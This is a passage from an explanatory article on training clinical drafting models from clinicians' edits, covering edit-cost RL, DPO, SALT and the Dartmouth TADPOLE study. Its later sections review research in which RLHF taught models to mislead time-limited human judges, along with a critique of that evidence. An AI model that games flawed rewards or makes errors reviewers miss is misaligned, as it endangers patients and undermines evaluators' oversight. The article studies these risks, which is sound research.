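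| DPO | No direct penalty for the wrong dose | No effect | Favours the right dose over the wrong one |
| RL on edit cost | Penalizes only the other sentence | Gives the draft the best possible score | Penalizes the draft, perhaps by one word |

Even when the nurse corrects an error, DPO can weaken the effect of the correction. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, studied pairs of structured records that differ in only a few tokens, such as one wrong label. Standard DPO can spread its updates over formatting and other shared text instead of concentrating them on the label. It can also widen the gap in likelihood between the two records while making some correct tokens less likely. They added a term that supports correct tokens when the model assigns them low confidence. On a dataset of scientific texts, their method improved scores for labels and links by about 12% relative to SFT.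 Their pairs came from experts and deliberately constructed errors, so the results may not carry over exactly to a nurse changing one word in a message.

### How edit cost can favour the wrong dose

The RL formula has a known solution. The model that minimizes it writes each draft with probability

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) exp(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A draft's new probability is therefore proportional to its original probability times exp(−cost/β).

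Take two drafts that the original model writes equally often. The correct one is clumsy, and half of reviewers rewrite a fifth of its words, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The other has the wrong dose but reads well. A fifth of reviewers notice the error and rewrite a quarter of the words, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If these are the only two options, the wrong draft's share is

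exp(−0.05/β) / [exp(−0.05/β) + exp(−0.10/β)]

At β = 0.05, the model writes the wrong draft 73% of the time, up from 50%. At β = 0.01, where the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker, it writes the wrong draft more than 99% of the time.

In this example, reviewers would have to catch the wrong dose more than 40% of the time before the correct draft had the lower average edit distance. Catching the error doesn't always help, though, because edit distance gives every word the same weight. If a reviewer can fix the dose by changing one word in a 20-word message, the wrong draft's average edit distance is at most 0.05, even when every reviewer corrects it. Training would still favour it over the clumsy but correct draft. A developer could fix this by giving medical corrections more weight, but no weighting helps when reviewers miss the error.

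An error doesn't by itself lower a draft's edit cost. If two drafts differ only in the dose, any chance that a reviewer corrects the wrong dose raises that draft's expected edit cost, and if no reviewer ever corrects it, the two drafts have the same edit cost. The wrong draft has a lower edit cost only when something else about it reduces editing. Leaving out a necessary qualification, such as "unless your last kidney test was abnormal", could reduce editing, just as omissions can lower the edit cost of a visit note.

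### What the guarantees assume about reviewers

Misra and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the three methods come close to the optimum π\* under certain conditions. Two of the conditions describe the user. Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user who sees draft *y* turns it into *y*′. The balance equation is

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π\*(*y*′ | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

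It means that users may sometimes make a text worse, but they are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, by the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under π\*. If π\* gives one reply three times the probability of another, users must be three times as likely to change the second into the first as the reverse.

The other assumption is that users have at least some minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best response. With both assumptions, Misra and colleagues show that editing brings the texts closer to the optimum:

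distance of edited texts from π\* ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from π\*

The distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of texts. If γ is 0.3, a round of editing removes at least 30% of the distance. SFT imitates the edited texts, so its guarantee includes an error that shrinks as γ grows but doesn't disappear with more data. The DPO guarantee doesn't contain γ, but it relies on the balance equation and on data that cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. The RL guarantee doesn't need either assumption about users (γ or the balance equation), but it does need a cost function that is simple enough to learn and a log with enough examples of drafts that the optimal model would write.

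The "best" response here is the one with the highest probability under π\*, which depends only on the original model and the edit cost. In the example with two drafts, that is the draft with the wrong dose. The RL guarantee still applies, so RL produces a model that usually writes the wrong dose.

At β = 0.05, the wrong draft is about 2.7 times as probable as the correct one under π\*. For the balance equation to hold, reviewers would have to change the correct draft into the wrong one about 2.7 times as often as the reverse. Real nurses presumably fix the error more often than they introduce it, so the assumption behind the DPO guarantee fails, and the pairs in the log would mostly favour the right dose. When reviewers miss many errors but rarely introduce them, DPO and RL can therefore favour different drafts.

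If reviewers never catch some kind of error, their chance of turning a draft that contains it into the correct reply is zero. Even if the best response is defined as the correct one, γ is then zero for that context, the factor 1 − γ is 1, and the theory no longer guarantees that editing brings the texts any closer to the correct ones. If reviewers never change the right dose into the wrong one either, the left side of the balance equation is 0/0, so the data contain no comparison between the two doses. If one reviewer in a thousand does make that change, the equation can hold only if the target gives the right dose a probability of zero. Collecting more records from the same reviewers doesn't solve either problem.

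Similar problems arise in training on human ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses cases where evaluators see only part of what happened but the training method assumes they saw everything. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect even when all the information is available. It cites an experiment in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, despite having unlimited time. The nurse could have checked the dose in the patient's record, but her not checking affects training in the same way as if the record had been unavailable.

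A missed error can also affect which drafts anyone reviews. Mirrokni and colleagues propose predicting which answers an editor would change and sending the editor mainly those. This uses the editor's time efficiently if the editor is as reliable as the researchers assume. With ordinary reviewers, a predictor trained on past edits would learn that drafts with the missed error are rarely changed, so fewer of them would reach a person.

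### Experiments with simulated users

Misra and colleagues' experiments grew out of CIPHER, a method that learns from edits without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning a model for every user is expensive and may undo the safety properties that developers tested before release. CIPHER instead has the language model write down the preference that explains each edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, it looks up the preferences it inferred from the most similar earlier documents, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct these preferences, unlike weights.

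Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user had a hidden style for each type of source, such as playful storytelling for news articles or an informal tone without a closing for personal emails. It left a draft alone if it matched that style and otherwise rewrote it. Compared with no learning, the best version of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

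If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it just used as if the user had confirmed it. Its memory contains only descriptions of style, so it wouldn't record the missed dose as a fact. But it would treat a preference like "brief, no caveats" as confirmed whether the omitted caveats were unnecessary or the user hadn't noticed they were missing.

Misra and colleagues used the same two tasks to compare methods that do change the weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B, a larger one, edited them. A strong user enforced every item in the hidden list of preferences, while a weak user enforced only a random selection each time. The researchers collected 20,000 records of summaries and 10,000 of emails for each type of user, then tested every trained model on 200 new documents per task, always with a strong user. The table gives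 the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft. This ratio can exceed 1 because users may add more words than the draft contained.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
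| SFT and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT did much better on summaries when it learned from the strong user's edits than from the weak user's, as the theory predicts for a method that depends on γ. DPO did better than SFT on both tasks when they learned from the weak user's edits. But when DPO learned from the strong user's edits, its summaries needed more editing than the untrained model's. Models trained with DPO or the combined method tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut long repetitions from every model's output before measuring. The main patterns remained when another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user in the test.

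The last row shows a system that keeps optimizing during use. It tries the three trained models and increasingly picks the one with the lowest average edit cost, with a bonus for models it has tried less often. Its worst-case gap to the best method was the smallest, at 0.159, but only slightly smaller than the combined method's 0.161. In a clinic, it would also shift towards the model whose errors the staff noticed least.

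Misra and colleagues did not test the RL method because it was hard to implement, so the prediction that edit cost favours a well-phrased wrong dose rests only on the formula. They also measured only edit distance and did not count factual errors. The simulated users edited according to a list of preferences, so a summary in the right style could have scored perfectly even with a false claim in it.

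The weak user is the closest these experiments come to an inattentive reviewer, but it doesn't represent an error that nobody catches. It picked which preferences to enforce at random, so each one shaped the edits in some records, and the model could learn them all from the full log. A closer test would use a simulated user who never enforces one particular preference, then check the results with a user who does. A real study would have to replace that preference with a factual error.

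### Training on clinicians' edits

Researchers tried training on real clinical edits before these experiments. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023), Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj described a method called SALT, which they tested on data from Abridge, where two of them worked. Ten physicians or their scribes had corrected AI-drafted notes as part of their ordinary work. The training data came from 70 notes, split into 1,279 short passages. On average, the edits changed only about 6% of the tokens.

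SALT compares the draft with the final text to find which words the user removed, added or kept. Training makes the removed words less likely and the added and kept words more likely. For a word with probability *p*, the basic penalty is −log(1 − *p*) if the user removed it and −log *p* if the user kept it. This solves part of DPO's problem with nearly identical texts, because it lowers the probability of only the removed words. In a comparison using GPT-2, an old and very small model, SALT's summaries overlapped more with the edited notes than DPO's did (0.394 against 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1).

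But SALT reinforces the wrong dose the user missed more directly than the other methods do. The words the user kept appear in both the draft and the final text, and SALT rewards them in both. Yao and colleagues call this overlap "human-verified information", which is accurate only if the user checked it. Their evaluation can't reveal the problem, because it compares new summaries with edited notes. If an edited note still contains a wrong dose, a model that repeats the dose gets a higher score. Yao and colleagues did acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a user had changed something because it was wrong or as a matter of taste.

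*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Abridge and two universities, finds that even correct edits can teach a model to make things up. The researchers examined edits to the assessment and plan in 30,000 visit notes and estimate that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that the material given to the model doesn't support. For example, a doctor might add a lab result that arrived after the visit. The addition is true, but a model trained to produce it from the recording alone may learn to invent results. The estimate is rough because it relies on an AI tagger, which flagged 57% of the notes, and on one researcher's hand check of 20 notes, which found that 80% were real cases.

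Jeong and colleagues couldn't publish the real edits, so they built a dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small open-weight models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. Supervised fine-tuning on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patients' records. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a score for matching medical concepts rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while an accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. For eight of ten admissions, nurse practitioners judged the original model's summary to be better supported by the records than the trained model's.

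Before a second round of training, Jeong and colleagues undid the unsupported edits. This kept most of the improvement in content and largely removed the loss of accuracy. The nurse practitioners rated the trained model's summaries as at least as well supported in nine of the ten admissions. The tagger that identified unsupported edits agreed with clinicians in 78% of cases for one of the models, so even an imperfect filter can help a lot. But the edits were simulated, and some information may have seemed unsupported only because the public dataset lacked the relevant notes.

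Jeong and colleagues criticize SALT for assuming that every edit is suitable for training. Their own filter examines only edits, so it can't find a wrong dose that nobody changed. It could also restore a wrong dose that a doctor had corrected. If the doctor knew the right dose from memory and it appears nowhere in the model's input, the filter may classify the correction as unsupported and undo it. Keeping the correction might teach the model to guess doses, so it would be safer to leave the record out of training or add the missing information to the model's input.

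### How much real corrections can help

Many edits do fix errors. In one example from SALT's data, a patient told the doctor that they had had no more chest pain, but the draft said only "chest pain", and the edit changed this to "Denies chest pain." A model trained with SFT, DPO or SALT can learn something useful from that record. For many common and visible errors, training on edits is probably one of the cheapest ways to improve a model, since experts have already made the corrections.

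There is also evidence that the drafts clinicians use are more accurate than those they discard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated error checker on drafts for 1,570 patient messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained an average of 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Some of the difference may come from clinicians using drafts for easier messages. A few subtle errors were more common in the used drafts. Failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care, for example, was 1.1 percentage points more common, but that is fewer than two of the 132 drafts and could be due to chance.

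Reviewers can also fix one problem and miss another, as some of the physicians in the patient-message simulation did. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who revised AI-written audio descriptions of films. In a scene from *Tangled*, one participant added that the heroine was hiding behind a clothes hanger, but still called her "the woman", as the draft had, instead of Rapunzel. Most editors left some subtle errors in place, especially errors about where things were. Because the participants were beginners describing films, we can't use the study to estimate how often a nurse would miss a dosing error.

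Pooling edits from many reviewers can help with errors that only some of them catch. Suppose nine nurses in ten never notice the wrong dose and the tenth always corrects it. SFT would reduce the error by only a tenth in each round, because 90% of the final texts would still contain it. DPO could do better, because the nine nurses' records contain no direct comparison between the doses, while all of the tenth nurse's corrections favour the right one. If the developer trains a separate model on each nurse's edits, perhaps to match her style, the other nine don't benefit from the tenth nurse's corrections.

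## The Dartmouth study: patient-message drafts trained to need fewer edits

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) tried SFT and DPO on real patient messages. They scored AI drafts by how much a clinician would have to add and delete. Training on clinicians' own replies improved the score, but the drafts then covered less of what clinicians wanted to tell patients.

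### The messages and the test sets

The researchers started with 610,000 portal messages from a rural health system, sent between January 2020 and September 2024. They matched patients' messages with clinicians' written replies, which produced 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. Each record also includes a chart summary with the patient's current problems, recent visits and medicines. They used 144,000 conversations for training and took their test messages from the other 2,000.

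The Dartmouth records contain no AI drafts, so the researchers had to estimate edits by comparing new drafts with replies that clinicians had written without them. The Stanford data behind *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, by contrast, pair each draft with the reply the clinician sent. SFT needs only the final text, so it works the same way on the Dartmouth replies as on edited drafts.

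To describe what a good reply contains, the researchers interviewed primary care clinicians and labelled sentences in real replies. They settled on eight themes: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medicines, medical assessment, treatment plans, logistics, coordination of care, and backup plans ("if this gets worse, call us"). They then built three test sets.

| Test set | Patient messages | Who wrote the replies used for comparison |
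|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 300 real messages | Four primary care nurses, for the study |
| Public | 100 partly synthetic messages | An experienced primary care doctor, for the study |
| Real-time | 300 real messages | 196 clinicians, during ordinary work |

For the ideal and public sets, the writers answered a survey about what they would include if they had unlimited time. The survey had a separate text box for each theme.

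### How edit-F1 works

The main score, edit-F1, compares a draft with the clinician's reply. For each sentence of the reply, a language model trained as a judge looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician could keep instead. If it finds one, the sentence counts as a match; otherwise, it counts as text the clinician would have to add. Any unmatched text in the draft counts as deletions.

precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

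recall = matches / (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains. In a test on 50 examples, the judge agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on whether there was a match.

Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who takes an acid reflux drug and complains of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Suppose the physician's full reply has four sentences, which offer sympathy, ask about pregnancy, tell her to make an appointment, and tell her to go to the emergency department if she can't keep fluids down. A long draft includes all of these except the pregnancy question and adds three sentences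 about the drug and her diet. A short draft only offers sympathy and tells her to make an appointment.

| Draft | Matches | Additions | Deletions | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The short draft scores higher even though it lacks the emergency warning, because edit-F1 gives every sentence the same weight. Edit-F1 does count the missing warning as an addition, whereas a hospital's edit log would count it only if the physician noticed it was missing.

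### What SFT removed

The researchers trained three open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3, a medical version of Llama called Aloe, and Qwen 3. The table shows their average results on the ideal test set. The last two columns are rough calculations from precision and recall.

| Drafts | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Sentences to add, per 100 in clinicians' replies | Sentences to delete, per 100 in clinicians' replies |
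|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 74 | about 350 |
| SFT | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 84 | about 90 |
| TADPOLE (a form of DPO) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 82 | about 120 |

SFT eliminated about three quarters of the unwanted text. Much of this was a real improvement, because the untrained models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, while clinicians did so in 34% and 19% of replies. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) that language models tend to go straight to a cause and a treatment where clinicians would first ask questions.

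But SFT also lost more than a third of the useful content. The drafts now contained 16 of every 100 sentences clinicians wanted, down from 26. The score still rose because there was so much more unwanted text to remove. If a clinician notices everything that is missing, the loss only means more typing. If they don't, the patient gets a reply without a question or warning that the longer draft might have included.

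The themes show more clearly what changed. These percentages are averages over all three test sets.

| Share of replies or drafts with each theme | Clinicians | Untrained model | SFT | TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup plans | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
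| Treatment plans | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |

SFT almost eliminated backup plans, which the untrained models had included nearly as often as clinicians did. Questions about symptoms were rare from the start, and training on 144,000 real replies did not make them more common. The classifier that assigned the themes was less accurate for backup plans (0.67, where 1 is perfect) than for questions about symptoms. The gap between 22% and 25% may therefore be a classification error, but the fall from 18% to 2% is probably too large to be one.

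Doctors call this kind of advice safety netting. It tells patients when to seek further help, which is especially important when the diagnosis is uncertain. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, cite reports that link its absence to harm. They found it in 64.5% of 318 recorded consultations with British family doctors, though a doctor has more opportunity to offer it in a face-to-face conversation than in a short written message.

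### Did the model copy rushed replies?

The clinicians' average of 22% hides very large differences between the test sets.

| Share of clinicians' replies | Real-time | Ideal | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup plan | 3% | 7% | 56% |
| With questions about symptoms | 5% | 23% | 79% |

The SFT models learned from replies that clinicians had sent during ordinary work, and their 2% rate of backup plans is close to the 3% rate in the real-time set. The most likely explanation is that the models learned what clinicians at this hospital usually write, though this is an inference because the study doesn't report how often backup plans appear in the training data.

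Clinicians may have left backup plans out of the real replies because they were in a hurry, but this is a further inference. In an appendix, Seegmiller and colleagues describe real-time replies as messy and often written under time pressure, and suggest this as one reason the models scored worse on them. Nurses with unlimited time asked about symptoms more than four times as often. However, they also had a text box prompting them to ask, and they were different people answering different messages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

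Some clinicians may have left out a backup plan because they had already arranged to see the patient or call back. In the British recordings, doctors gave no safety-netting advice for 298 of the patients' problems, but had planned some kind of follow-up for 71% of those. A model that imitates the written reply learns to omit the advice without arranging the follow-up.

*Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model fine-tuned at Vanderbilt University Medical Center on about 499,000 pairs of patient messages and replies. Some of the model's answers about prescriptions didn't name the drug. Clinicians' replies had the same gap, probably because the record system had already sent the patient the prescription details, not because of haste. Four physicians rated replies to ten questions and scored the model's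 about the same as the clinicians' own. Such a comparison is unlikely to reveal an omission they share.

The choice of test replies can also hide the problem. On the real-time set, SFT had the highest edit-F1, at 0.15, compared with 0.14 for TADPOLE and 0.10 for the untrained models. That lead over TADPOLE is tiny, but a hospital that judged drafts against its own past replies would have had no reason to reject SFT, which had nearly stopped giving backup plans.

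SFT doesn't always shorten drafts. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment on hospital summaries, the simulated edits often added missing details, and Qwen's summaries grew from an average of 109 words to 220 after training on the filtered edits. SFT on edited patient messages might also preserve more backup plans than the Dartmouth models did, because a clinician may well leave a sensible warning in a draft even if she wouldn't have typed it herself.

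### Training pairs that put the themes back

TADPOLE (Thematic Agentic Direct Preference Optimization for Learning Enhancement) further trains the SFT model with DPO. The researchers had the SFT model write 8,000 replies, 1,000 for each theme. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, then rewrote each reply twice, once to add content on that theme and once to remove it. For the backup-plan theme, one version might end with "If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage" while the other leaves it out. DPO trained the model to favour the fuller version.

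DPO can't correct an omission that reviewers overlook if its training pairs come from ordinary edits. The two replies in each TADPOLE pair differ specifically in the content that reviewers might overlook, so nobody has to notice that it is missing. But the researchers have to decide in advance what a good reply should include.

The idea for the pairs came from Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*. They took follow-up questions from an online health forum and had a language model rewrite each one to be better or worse in a single respect, such as clarity or medical accuracy. They tested the trained models in simulated consultations that ended with a multiple-choice medical question. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 73% correctly before training, 85% after SFT on the human-written questions, and 88% after DPO on the pairs. For a smaller model,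 the figures were 74%, 79% and 88%. The models learned to ask questions quite well from SFT, presumably because every training example was a question. In the Dartmouth study, questions were probably a small part of what the models learned to imitate.

TADPOLE restored backup plans and questions about symptoms to roughly the same frequency as in clinicians' replies, but the drafts didn't always include them in response to the same messages. Seegmiller and colleagues measured this overlap with an F1 score for each theme. The score is 1 if the drafts and the clinicians' replies include the theme for the same messages. On the ideal set, TADPOLE scored 0.45 for questions about symptoms, compared with 0.05 for the untrained models and 0.08 for SFT. For backup plans, it scored only 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the untrained models and 0.07 for SFT.

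TADPOLE also recovered little of the specific content that SFT had lost. Recall on the ideal set rose from 0.16 to 0.18, still well below the original 0.26. A quarter of a model's drafts can include "call us if you have any concerns" without listing the symptoms a particular patient should watch for. Edwards and colleagues note that doctors and patients have questioned the value of such vague advice, although more than half of the safety-netting advice in their recordings was generic.

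The results depended on which texts the researchers paired. When they trained the models to favour the fuller reply over the SFT model's original one, edit-F1 on the ideal set was 0.10, compared with 0.14 when they paired the fuller reply with the stripped one. They chose the second method because it did best on that same test set, so its score may be slightly inflated.

### A colleague's reply as a draft

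Clinicians would also edit each other's replies heavily. For 40 messages in the public set, the researchers collected replies from a doctor and two nurses, then treated each person's reply as a draft for the others. The average edit-F1 was 0.24.

A patient wrote about weakness that made everyday activities harder. One clinician asked where the weakness was and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure at home. Another asked about nausea, blood in bowel movements and foods that triggered the symptoms. Both told the patient to make an appointment. Either reply would score poorly as a draft for the other clinician, but that wouldn't make it wrong. Many of the edits the score predicts must therefore reflect individual judgment.

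All three clinicians left out a backup plan for 47% of the 40 messages and disagreed about whether to include one for the rest. Some clinicians said these plans burden patients more than they help. Omitting one is therefore not always a mistake, but a model that almost never includes backup plans can't be matching them to the patients who need them.

Personal preferences are also hard to separate from general improvements after the fact. Jeong and colleagues had an AI tagger sort edits into those that would improve notes for everyone and those that reflected one clinician's habits. The tagger agreed with nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous on 16.

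### What a 25% reduction in edits means

Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 26% with a prompt that listed the eight themes, and the best of the TADPOLE models, a version of Qwen 3, reached 25%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also reached 25%, with a minimal prompt and no training on the hospital's messages. All three figures are for the public set of 100 messages, because the researchers did not send private patient data to commercial models. They did not train the commercial models, although NEPM reports that the team trained all six models in the study on patients' messages.

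The percentage is less impressive than it may sound, because it compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing a new reply. A clinician who starts from a blank reply has nothing to delete. By the same rough calculation as before, for every 100 sentences in the doctor's replies, Gemini's drafts would leave 57 to write and about 170 to delete. Deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, so the drafts might still save time, but edit-F1 can't show whether they do.

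Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the research team, told Dartmouth that a draft would probably bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. He also said that TADPOLE's improvements could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but the study did not measure time.

No clinician edited these drafts before sending them to a patient, and the study did not measure missed errors. Edit-F1 doesn't measure factual accuracy either. The researchers plan next to measure how long doctors spend editing AI drafts.

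## Does training on human approval make errors harder to catch?

Training on edits can leave the errors reviewers miss in place even if reviewers stay as good at finding errors as before. A more serious concern is that training lowers the catch rate itself, because the model learns to make the kinds of mistakes people believe. No published experiment seems to have tested this with edits. A direct test would train a model on reviewers' edits, give reviewers drafts the model wrote before and after training, with known errors in each, and compare how many they corrected. Researchers have run similar tests on models that learned from ratings or from automatic imitations of human judgement, but the best-known result is disputed.

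### Judges with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They chose two tasks where they could be certain whether an answer was right.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could look at the passage, but reading all of it at a normal speed would take about 15 minutes.

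In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, people earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

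Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic stand-ins for these judges. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and the full set of tests (0.49).

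| Task and reward | Rise in people's approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The increases Wen and colleagues highlight, 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, come from the first and last rows. The share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 59% to 35% in the first case and from 70% to 52% in the last. With the task-specific reward model, the share of all answers, right and wrong, that people misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

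A catch rate can also fall because a better model no longer makes the easy errors, as in the comparison of translation systems. Wen and colleagues limited this effect by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This works less well for programming tasks, because the model may write a program that fails obviously before training and one that fails subtly afterwards.

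The judges seem to have worked just as hard on the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on both models' reading answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most judges made more mistakes with the trained models, including nine of the ten programmers, but with so few programmers that result was barely statistically significant.

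When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. But Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding correctness can also make answers harder to check. They trained OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The models became more accurate, but people with limited time found their solutions difficult to evaluate. Adding a reward for solutions that a smaller model could check made them easier for people to judge but reduced accuracy somewhat.

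### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect may come from mistakes in the experiment. They had planned to build on the work and found the mistakes when they looked at its code.

In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They had no way to check whether an argument was true, so they could only reward arguments that sounded true. The model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. When they reproduced the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about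 98% of the time.

When neither the model nor its grader can identify the correct answer, training can improve only how convincing the model's argument sounds.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

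They then re-ran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and its reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer instead of after it. In the original setup, accuracy had slipped from about 52% to 50% while the reward kept rising. With these fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

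They also tried cutting the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still didn't return. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. So the original result looks fragile even if cutting the passages was a fair test.

The re-run involved no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors had become harder to catch. But accuracy rose so much that people might accept fewer wrong answers overall, even if they caught a smaller share of them. Suppose people accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment. In the original setup, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would rise from about 22% (0.48 × 0.467) to 35% (0.50 × 0.702). In the repaired setup, it would fall from about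 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702).

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. People with limited time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates the supervision models get in practice. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, and the model was trained against a reward model, not the people it misled. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They still call the deception unintended, but accept that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as unintended.

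Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these features. They also point out that the earlier research that inspired the missing passage, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), gave its judges more help. Those judges couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which quotations came from it, so a model couldn't simply invent its evidence.

Even with that tool, an AI judge that heard only one side became less accurate as the researchers selected more strongly for persuasiveness, generating several arguments for an answer and keeping the most persuasive. When two models argued for opposite answers, greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same contrast after DPO training, which raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points in debates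 but produced no such gain with a single adviser. An AI draft is much more like the single adviser, since the nurse sees one reply and nothing argues for a different one.

### A reviewer who doesn't open the chart

For a company training a general-purpose model, a reward model that has no access to the passage is a bug. A hospital can end up with the same arrangement even when all its software works as intended, because a nurse can approve a reply without opening the patient's chart.

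If the drafting model also lacks the relevant record, training on the reviewer's approval can make replies more convincing but is unlikely to make them more accurate. If the model has the record and reviewers usually check it, the repaired experiment gives reason to expect real improvement. The most common case may be in between, where the model has the record but the reviewer rarely checks it. Neither experiment covers this case, because Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both the model and the reward model at the same time.

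Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person who sees only part of a situation forms a belief about the rest and judges the output by its average value under that belief:

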